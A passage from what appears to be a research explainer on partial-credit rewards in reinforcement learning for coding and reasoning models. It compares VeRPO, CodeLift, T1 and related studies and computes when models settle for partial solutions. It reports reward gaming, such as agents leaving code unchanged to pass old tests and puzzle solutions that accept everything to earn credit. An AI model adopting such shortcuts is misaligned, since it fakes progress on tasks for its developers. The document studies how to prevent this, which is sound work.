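$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-2\rho_j)}{N_j}, \qquad N_j = \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The numerator gives more weight to tests that fewer programs pass. N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and σ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar. A hundred equally easy tests therefore share about as much weight as one such test would have alone. The training program recalculates the weights from the current rollouts.

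In the paper's example, a problem has 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass:

| | Program A | Program B | Passes all easy tests, no hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

Program B makes more progress on the hard tests, but only the VeRPO weights give it the higher score. Weighting tests by difficulty alone doesn't put B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests as hard ones.

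The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how the weights affect the incentive to settle. A full solution would score 1 under the pass rate, 21.7 with the difficulty weights and 0.82 with the VeRPO weights. If failed attempts earn nothing, the break-even probability is 91% under the pass rate, 69% with the difficulty weights and 18% with the VeRPO weights. VeRPO also gives a separate reward for passing every test, which is 0.95 if the model succeeds on its first try. This reward lowers the break-even probability to about 8%.

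A simpler way to favor the last few tests is to square the score, as *RefineRL* (2026) does with the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. Squaring the plain pass rates in the ten-test problem would lower the credit for the easy program from 0.8 to 0.64 and for the faulty efficient one from 0.2 to 0.04. The break-even probability would fall only from 75% to 62.5%.

### Results with VeRPO

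Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems and tested it on six benchmarks. When the model had one try per problem, VeRPO scored 1.26 percentage points higher on average than GRPO with a binary reward. When it had up to four tries and saw the test results after each, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on problems from the competition site Codeforces, where the success rate rose from 31.6% to 40.4%.

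The paper also reports what happens on the Codeforces problems with other kinds of partial credit:

| Partial credit for each try | Without a separate reward for full solutions | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| VeRPO weights | 37.6% | 40.4% |

Without partial credit, VeRPO's other changes raise the success rate from 31.6% to 34.7%. These changes include dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and reducing the reward for solutions that take more tries. Adding partial credit with VeRPO's weights raises the rate by a further 5.8 points, while adding the plain pass rate raises it by only 1.1. The pass rate on its own does worse than the binary reward, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. Each variant has only one score, so differences of about a point may be noise.

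Li and colleagues' weights are much weaker than VeRPO's, which may explain why only VeRPO's helped. Li and colleagues ranked each problem's tests by how often programs from three models passed them and labeled roughly the lowest third as hard. If 90 of 100 tests are easy and their pass rates differ slightly, this third contains the 10 hard tests and about 23 easy ones. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for easy, medium and hard tests, a program that fails only the 10 hard tests would earn 0.85, compared with 0.90 under the plain pass rate. Their weights also stayed fixed during training, and they gave no separate reward for a full solution. VeRPO's average gain was also small with one try per problem, the setting Li and colleagues used.

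### Software agents that avoid changing code

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently tested both kinds of weights in *CodeLift*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix reported problems in existing software. Most tests in such tasks check that old features still work, so an agent passes them by leaving the code unchanged. Only a few tests check the requested change.

Training with the plain pass rate collapsed, as did training with difficulty weights modeled on those of Li and colleagues. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the agent's validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 updates in a row. Changes that made things worse lowered the reward 3.71 times as much on average as changes that made things better raised it. If every change had one of these two average effects, changing the code would raise the expected reward only if at least 79%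 of changes were improvements. Late in the pass-rate run, patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58% of the total positive advantage.

This looks like settling, but we can't tell the cause from these numbers. Using the pass-rate reward to score the agent that was trained with a binary reward would help to find it.

The adapted version of VeRPO didn't collapse. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved in one try on two software repair benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro is the harder one and often requires changes to several files.

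| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| VeRPO, adapted | 34.5 | 19.5 |
| CodeLift, final patch only | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift, full method | 38.3 | 20.2 |

VeRPO matched the binary reward on one benchmark and beat it by three points on the other. CodeLift's lead over VeRPO needs confirmation, because CodeLift is the researchers' own method and they trained this model only once with each reward.

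CodeLift treats tests as a single group if exactly the same patches pass them. In one case from the paper, three tests checked for the same kind of warning, while two other requirements had one test each. A patch that added only the warnings passed seven of nine tests, and a patch that met both other requirements but lacked the warnings passed six. The first patch had the higher pass rate, 0.78 to 0.67. CodeLift counted the three warning tests once, so the second patch scored higher, 0.63 to 0.38.

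Groups of tests get more weight when fewer distinct patches pass them, and tests that every patch passes get none. So if no patch in a group of rollouts breaks an old feature, leaving the code alone earns no credit for the old tests. If one patch breaks something, those tests regain some weight. The full method also scores intermediate versions of the code, so an agent that finds a correct repair and later ruins it still gets credit for the repair.

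## Remedies when full solutions pay more but are not found

In a genuine local optimum, full solutions already earn more reward than partial ones. Developers therefore only have to help the model until its attempts at full solutions succeed often enough to earn more on average than partial solutions do. After that, the original reward should sustain those attempts without the extra help. Which kind of help works depends mostly on the current success probability p0.

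*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this by training four models on a deliberately trivial task, writing one exact movie quote. The binary reward gave credit only for outputs that contained the quote, with a deduction for extra text. The partial credit depended on how many single-character edits would turn the output into the quote. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the quote.

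| Model | Before training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | above 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the model that started at 3.5%, the binary reward was enough, although the model needed about 40 updates before it began to improve. Below 1%, partial credit helped a lot, but the model that never wrote the quote in 10,000 samples didn't learn it with either reward. The four models differ in other ways, so the table doesn't give exact thresholds. But when Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B until it wrote the quote 14% of the time, the binary reward raised that to 98.7% and partial credit did worse. They suggest that credit for close matches gave too little incentive to get the quote exactly right.

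### When attempts already pay but are rare

The earlier model attempts a full solution in 1% of its rollouts and succeeds in half of those attempts. Training already makes attempts more common, but slowly. The developers can keep the reward unchanged and ask for attempts in some training prompts, or briefly fine-tune the model on a mix of attempts and settled outputs. If half of all rollouts are attempts, the logit of attempting grows about 25 times as fast as at 1%. Some prompts should stay unchanged, because the model might otherwise learn to attempt full solutions only on request.

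Drawing more rollouts per problem also helps, since more groups then contain an attempt at a full solution. With GRPO, developers should also remove the division by the standard deviation. Under that division, a lone attempt that succeeds half the time has an average advantage of zero, even though it earns more on average than settling for partial credit.

More rollouts don't help while attempts at a full solution earn less reward on average than settling for partial credit. They make the gradient estimate more accurate, but following the accurate gradient makes attempts rarer. Developers first have to change the rollouts' rewards or how training combines them.

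### Lowering the credit while some attempts succeed

In the earlier example where attempts succeed 5% of the time, lowering the credit for settling from 0.5 to below 0.24, or removing partial credit altogether, immediately gives attempts a higher average reward than settling. In the two-parameter model, removing partial credit cut the time until 90% of attempts succeeded from about 1,500 units to about 60. The experiment with two writing constraints is a real example of this remedy, since models often learned both constraints only under the binary reward.

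With a binary reward, a model may train for many updates before its success rate rises. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Before this training, the model could already fully solve some of the easiest problems, so they used a binary reward from the start. The success rate on the 6,000 training problems stayed close to zero until around update 200, when it jumped to about 70%. Someone who stopped the run at update 150 would have concluded that the reward was too sparse.

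The lower credit can be temporary. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the original reward favors attempts once they succeed more than 37.5% of the time, so the developers can restore it then. Restoring it is useful if partial solutions have some value to users on problems that the model can't solve.

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the model settled on partial solutions is usually better than continuing from the settled model. Policy gradient training is slow to undo learned behavior, and a settled model makes few attempts that it could learn anything new from.

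### Rewarding the best of several rollouts

Instead of lowering the credit, developers can change the objective so that only the best of several rollouts counts. Let q be the chance that one rollout is a full solution. The chance that at least one of k rollouts is a full solution, known as *pass@k*, and its gradient are

$$J_k = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad \nabla J_k = k\,(1-q)^{k-1}\,\nabla q.$$

The ordinary binary reward has the gradient ∇q, so on a single problem pass@k rescales the gradient without changing its direction. For k = 8, the scaling factor is 7.5 if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and 0.06 if it solves it half the time. Compared with the ordinary objective, pass@8 therefore increases the harder problem's weight relative to the easier one's by a factor of about 120. But if no rollout succeeds, the estimate of ∇q is zero and remains zero after rescaling.

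With partial credit, the natural counterpart is the expected *highest* reward among k rollouts, and this does change the direction. One way to estimate its gradient is to give each rollout the advantage

$$A_i = \max_j r_j - \max_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

which is how much the group's best reward would fall without rollout i. The second term doesn't depend on rollout i, so it works like a baseline and doesn't bias the estimate.

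Consider three groups of eight in which partial solutions earn 0.5:

| Group | Full solution | Each partial solution | Each zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 partial, 7 zeros | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 partial, 3 zeros | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 full, 5 partial, 2 zeros | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A partial solution gets a positive advantage only if its group contains no other partial solution and no better rollout. Partial credit therefore teaches the model to write partial solutions while they are rare, and its effect fades once they are common. Under RLOO, by contrast, the five partial solutions in the second group would each have an advantage of 0.214.

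A completely settled policy is no longer a local optimum under this objective. If seven rollouts settle and one attempts a full solution, the best reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and still s if it fails. The attempt therefore raises the expected best reward by p(1 − s), which is positive whenever the success probability p is above zero. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the gain is 0.025. Under the ordinary objective, with b = 0.2, the same attempt would earn 0.26 less on average than settling. The settled rollouts serve the same purpose as the saved copy that an agent can submit when its attempt fails.

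The drawback is that a policy can score well on this objective while failing often. If attempts succeed 5% of the time and failures always earn 0.2, the best policy for k = 8 attempts a full solution in about 72% of rollouts. Its best-of-eight reward averages 0.61, compared with 0.50 for settling, but a single output averages only 0.31. A user who receives one answer is therefore worse off until training raises the success rate. The objective also provides little training signal on problems that the model usually solves, so it is poor at making a model reliable. Developers should return to the ordinary objective once the success rate of attempts exceeds the break-even probability.

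### When no rollout is a full solution

If the model never produces a full solution, a binary reward is always zero and gives no training signal. Removing partial credit then makes matters worse. Something has to raise p0 first, and partial credit is one possible way to do that.

Sun and colleagues tested this on *Manufactoria*, one part of their DELTA benchmark of synthetic programming problems. It is based on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a small text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model can't have seen solutions before. In the HAS puzzles, the factory must accept the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 tries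 each.

| Reward | What happened | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | no progress | none |
| Pass rate | progress stopped after about 100 updates | under 0.01% |
| Pass rate first, then binary | under 1% for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise | 100% at the end |

The run with the pass-rate reward alone appears to have been in a genuine local optimum. The model from the last row solves practically every puzzle, so it would also earn close to 1 under the pass-rate reward. The same model could thus reach a policy that earned more than the one the pass-rate run ended with. Part of the explanation may be that a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which acceptance is correct, so it easily earns partial credit without recognizing the pattern.

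The switch to a binary reward works only if the warm-up has produced at least a few full solutions. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01%, a full solution would appear about once in 13 updates, or about 35 times in 450 updates. These are very few, but under the binary reward only full solutions are reinforced. Standard GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.9, and groups without a success cause no update. Under the pass-rate reward, those groups would keep reinforcing partial solutions.

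Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long wait before the sudden rise. They stored successful outputs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They also showed the model the failing tests after a failed answer and let it continue. This again made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong answer despite the feedback.

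The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder puzzle family called PREPEND, the pass rate rose a little and leveled off. The model never produced a full solution, so a binary reward would have had nothing to reinforce.

### Why a warm-up made no difference on ordinary coding problems

Li and colleagues used almost the same schedule on competitive programming problems, but it performed only as well as the binary reward. One reason is that their model could already solve many of the problems, so the binary reward provided feedback from the first update and the warm-up was unnecessary.

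This doesn't explain why the warm-up failed to help the model solve the problems it could not already solve. Each of those problems probably needs its own method. The HAS puzzles all need much the same method, so a single success can help with the other 741. The successful run used about 420,000 rollouts over roughly 550 updates, all for practice on the same skill. Li and colleagues' run had more rollouts, about 790,000, but only about 223 for each of its 3,521 problems, and success on one problem may not help much with the others. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed training sets, in which the model sees any particular hard problem too rarely.

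The partial scores may also have been less useful. Li and colleagues found that pass-rate updates from groups without a full solution hardly raised the probability of a known full solution. Sun and colleagues didn't measure this, but their warm-up evidently moved the model toward full solutions. Developers considering a warm-up can first make this measurement on a few unsolved problems. If the probability doesn't rise, hundreds of updates with partial credit are unlikely to prepare the model for a binary reward.

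### Adding problems of the right difficulty

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a case where changing the training problems worked after several more sophisticated methods had failed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in star-shaped graphs. In the hard version, a central node has ten branches of ten nodes each. The model receives a list of connections and has to write the path from the center to a given end point. It never succeeded before training.

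They compared four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, with a plain binary reward.
- VinePPO, which lets the model continue several times from each intermediate step. A step earns credit if it raises the share of continuations that succeed.
- Progress rewards, which work similarly but let a different model, the *prover*, write the continuations.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning, which aims for at least one success among several outputs and should make outputs more diverse.

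All four methods stayed at zero on the hard graphs but succeeded on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. The methods and their implementation were therefore sound, but they needed p0 to be above zero.

With VinePPO, if every continuation fails, no step changes the success rate, so every step earns zero and the dense reward gives no more signal than the binary one. To give the progress rewards a better chance, Prakash and Buvanesh used provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then earned nonzero credit, but the trained model still failed, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that can't continue from it.

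Best-of-N fine-tuning failed in another way. The tested version gives outputs very large weights when failure is almost certain, which led to huge updates away from failed outputs. It failed even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the plain method could learn. The factor in the pass@k gradient above never exceeds k, so an implementation based on that formula would avoid this problem, but it still couldn't learn without a success.

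What worked was to mix easier graphs into the training set and keep the plain binary reward:

| Added graphs | Does the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes, about 85% solved |
| all three kinds | yes |

The easier graphs must require the same method as the hard ones. When trained on graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When each branch had only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection and never had to backtrack. Graphs with five branches of five nodes require a proper search, and a model trained only on these solved about 65% of the hard graphs.

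Sun and colleagues found the same thing with their puzzles. They trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate puzzles involved tapes that match a pattern, the model went on to master HAS. When they required reading colors as binary digits and comparing numbers, the model made little progress on HAS.

For the grid-of-products problem, a useful easier problem might ask for the same products along a single long row. The row must be long enough that the easy program, which computes one enormous integer, runs out of time, so that the model has to build up products from both ends. A tiny grid would be even easier, but it would only give the model more practice at writing the easy program.

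Developers often can't tell in advance which problems have the right difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level, since the mix of all three kinds also worked. They tested this on only one artificial task and one small model, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to programming or mathematics. If the added problems also give partial credit, developers have to check that the model doesn't learn to settle for it.

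Many developers leave out the problems that the model can't solve. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes training a small model on coding problems that it had solved in one to five of eight rollouts. A problem with a success rate of 1% would pass this filter only about 8% of the time. The training used a pass-rate reward, but on problems where full solutions already appeared regularly, so it provides little evidence about whether such a reward helps when the model finds no full solutions. A second stage rewarded efficient algorithms, but only in programs that passed every test. Such a bonus is useful if slow programs can also pass the tests, because an efficient program then gets a higher reward than a slow one.

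### Giving the model the start of a solution

If developers have a correct solution to a hard problem but no suitable easier problems, they can create some by giving the model the first part of the solution. *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration, 2026) trains models on hard reasoning problems this way. This first part is "privileged" because the model has it only during training. The training is "on-policy" because the model writes the rest itself and learns from its own continuations, whereas fine-tuning on complete solutions would train it to copy text that it might never have written.

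An example shows why prefixes can help. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each of them right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. If the prompt contains the first seven steps, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, which is often enough to learn from a binary reward. If practice raises its success rate on each of the last three steps to 90%, the developers can shorten the prefix to four steps and the model still succeeds 9% of the time. Without any prefix, its success rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.6%.

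Prefixes raise the success rate on prompts that contain them, but the developers care about the original prompts. Training should therefore include some prompts without a prefix, and the developers should measure p0 only on those. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a model that succeeds 0.6% of the time without a prefix still gets more reward by settling for partial solutions, so it would return to them on the original prompts even if it did well with prefixes. Combining prefixes with a binary reward is safer until p0 exceeds the break-even probability of 37.5%.

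A prefix can also keep the model from settling for the easy program. If the program in the prompt already builds up products from the front of the grid, the model would have to abandon that work to write the easy one. Most of its rollouts are then attempts at the full solution, so training compares successful attempts with failed ones.

### A problem on which near misses earned 0.6

Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

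$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. The pair (0, 0) is counted twice, so the correct answer is 117.

A correct answer earned 1, and the near miss 118 earned 0.6. For any other answer, a second language model checked five steps of the reasoning, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The reward dropped by 0.3 if the model went in circles and by 0.5 if it left out the required answer format. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer in 128 tries.

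| Starting model | Before training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model benefited greatly from partial credit, although a near miss earned more than half of the full reward. Giving later steps more weight probably helped. Clay and colleagues warn that equal credit for every step, such as 0.15, could lead a model to stop after three steps, which would earn 0.45 instead of the 0.20 they earn under the actual weights. If continuing meant risking all of that credit, the model would need a 45% chance of success to break even with equal credit, compared with 20% under the actual weights.

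The credit for 118 may have made the problem harder than necessary. Without it, that answer would earn 0.35 for the first four steps. A model that tried to correct the double counting and got it wrong would also earn 0.35, so it would lose nothing by trying. With the extra credit, 118 earns 0.6, and the attempt has to succeed (0.6 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 38% of the time to earn as much on average. The unmodified model evidently got past this point.

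The model that had learned to avoid the correct answer, 117, never gave it, though its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues present this rise as evidence that partial credit can rebuild the intermediate reasoning. The model also seems to have plateaued at partial credit, since 0.6 is the most it can earn without the correct answer. The same network can average more than 0.92, as the unmodified model does, so this appears to be a genuine local optimum.

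The KL penalty is another possible explanation. In the paper's training procedure, the penalty uses the starting model as its reference, which almost never answers 117. If the starting model gives near misses a hundred million times as often as correct answers, then for any β above 0.022 the best policy also gives near misses more often than correct answers. Measuring both probabilities in the starting model would help settle the question.

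### T1, an agent rewarded for each test it passes

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used partial credit to train a much larger model at Tencent. T1 has 122 billion parameters and carries out long tasks on a Linux command line. Many training tasks were too hard for it to finish. The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, regardless of how many tests the task had.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the runs had these results:

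| Run | Starting point | Reward | Fully solved before | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, older tasks | base model | binary | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Unfiltered new tasks | fine-tuned model | tests passed | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Selected new tasks (T1) | fine-tuned model | tests passed | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The binary run started from the weaker base model and improved on it by three tasks. Yang and colleagues stress that the run never reached the fine-tuned model's 49.4%, but it didn't start from that model. It also used different training tasks and an untrained *critic*, the network that predicts rewards and serves as the baseline, and it lacked one of the later methods for keeping training stable. They acknowledge that they have no experiment that changes only the reward. The gain from 49.4% to 64.0% therefore shows that training with partial credit can produce many more full solutions,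 but not that a binary reward would have failed from the same start.

Partial credit alone wasn't enough either. The researchers tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward. The average reward showed no trend, and the model solved 51.7% of the benchmark after 10 updates and again after 20, when they last tested it. The T1 run, which used a critic, reached 56.2% after 10 updates. The researchers attribute the difference partly to groups in which all runs earn the same reward, and partly to having to run each long task several times.

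Dividing the number of tests passed by 20, instead of by the number of tests in the task, doesn't reduce the incentive to settle for a partial solution. If a task has four tests, passing three earns 0.15 and passing all four earns 0.20. The partial solution still earns three quarters of the full reward, as it would with a pass rate, so the break-even probability is the same. Dividing by 20 does give more weight to tasks with more tests. A full solution to a task with 20 tests earns 1, five times as much as a full solution to a task with four.

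The paper lists two variants of reward shaping among its failures. One added a length penalty to the reward to stop the agent from prolonging its runs to pass more tests. With the penalty, runs grew beyond 50 turns without leveling off. In the final version, which had no length penalty, the average training run grew from about 10 turns to about 21 and then leveled off. An earlier reward, based on the pass rate, gave 1 for a full solution and at most 0.4 for anything else, which would have lowered the break-even probability. The researchers kept it for comparison but chose the plain count because they wanted harder tasks, which have more tests, to carry more reward.

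The gains were largest on tasks of medium difficulty, where the share of full solutions rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%, possibly in part because of how the training program collected runs. To save time, it started about 560 runs for each update, kept the first 512 to finish, and canceled the rest. Slow runs are more likely to belong to hard tasks, so the agent may have lost some of the experience it most needed to learn from.

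### Why partial credit helped in some runs and not in others

Partial credit made little difference in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it was followed by large gains in T1, on the AIME problem and in the puzzle runs. The most obvious difference is what a partial score measures. On the AIME problem, it measured steps that lead to the correct answer. In T1's tasks, the tests covered separate requirements, and the researchers had rejected tasks with shortcuts or weak tests. In competitive programming, however, a program can pass most tests with a method that will never pass all of them.

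Command-line agents also keep most of their work when an attempt at the next requirement fails. Their fallback credit is close to what they would earn by settling for a partial solution, so the break-even probability is low even if partial credit is high. Tev's agents have the same advantage, but Li and colleagues' model didn't, because it had to submit a single program.

The binary reward was a weak baseline on the AIME problem, because only one in 26 outputs was correct at first. It was a much stronger baseline for Li and colleagues, whose model already solved many of its training problems. T1 has no comparable binary run. The AIME experiment has a proper comparison, but it used a single problem, with a reward written for that problem, and tested the model on the same problem. It shows that well-chosen partial credit can lead a model to a full solution it rarely finds, but not how to write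 such a reward for thousands of problems.

### When both causes are present

A reward can be misweighted and full solutions can be hard to find at the same time. In the earlier example of misweighted credit, settling earns 0.5 and a failed attempt earns 0.2, so attempting a full solution has a higher expected reward than settling only if the success probability is above 37.5%. Practice can raise that probability from 5% to at most 30%.

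The developers should correct the reward first. If they began by raising p0 to 25% with prefixes or easier problems, an attempt would still earn only 0.40. Once the extra help ended, training would make attempts rarer again and the work would be lost. They also wouldn't know how far to raise p0, because the target depends on the reward.

Suppose the developers lower the credit for settling to 0.35. The break-even probability falls to 18.75%. An attempt would be worth 0.44 once the model is as good at attempts as it can get, which is now more than it gets for settling. But an attempt today is worth only 0.24, so a model that already settles would keep doing so. The credit is no longer misweighted, but settling is now a genuine local optimum, for which the remedies in this section work. The developers can add easier problems or prefixes until attempts on the original prompts succeed more than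 18.75% of the time, and then continue training with the corrected reward alone.

If the model never produces a full solution, developers should keep some partial credit when they correct the reward. In the puzzle experiment, the pass-rate reward led to a suboptimal policy, but without it the binary reward had nothing to reinforce. If a misweighted reward is the only source of feedback, developers can use it for a short warm-up and switch away from it as soon as full solutions begin to appear.

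After each change, they have to measure s, b and the success rate again, because practice may also lead the model to better partial solutions. If the model earned 0.45 instead of 0.35 by settling, the break-even probability would rise to 31%, just above the 30% success rate that attempts can reach. The partial credit would then be misweighted again, and more practice at full solutions would not keep the model from settling.
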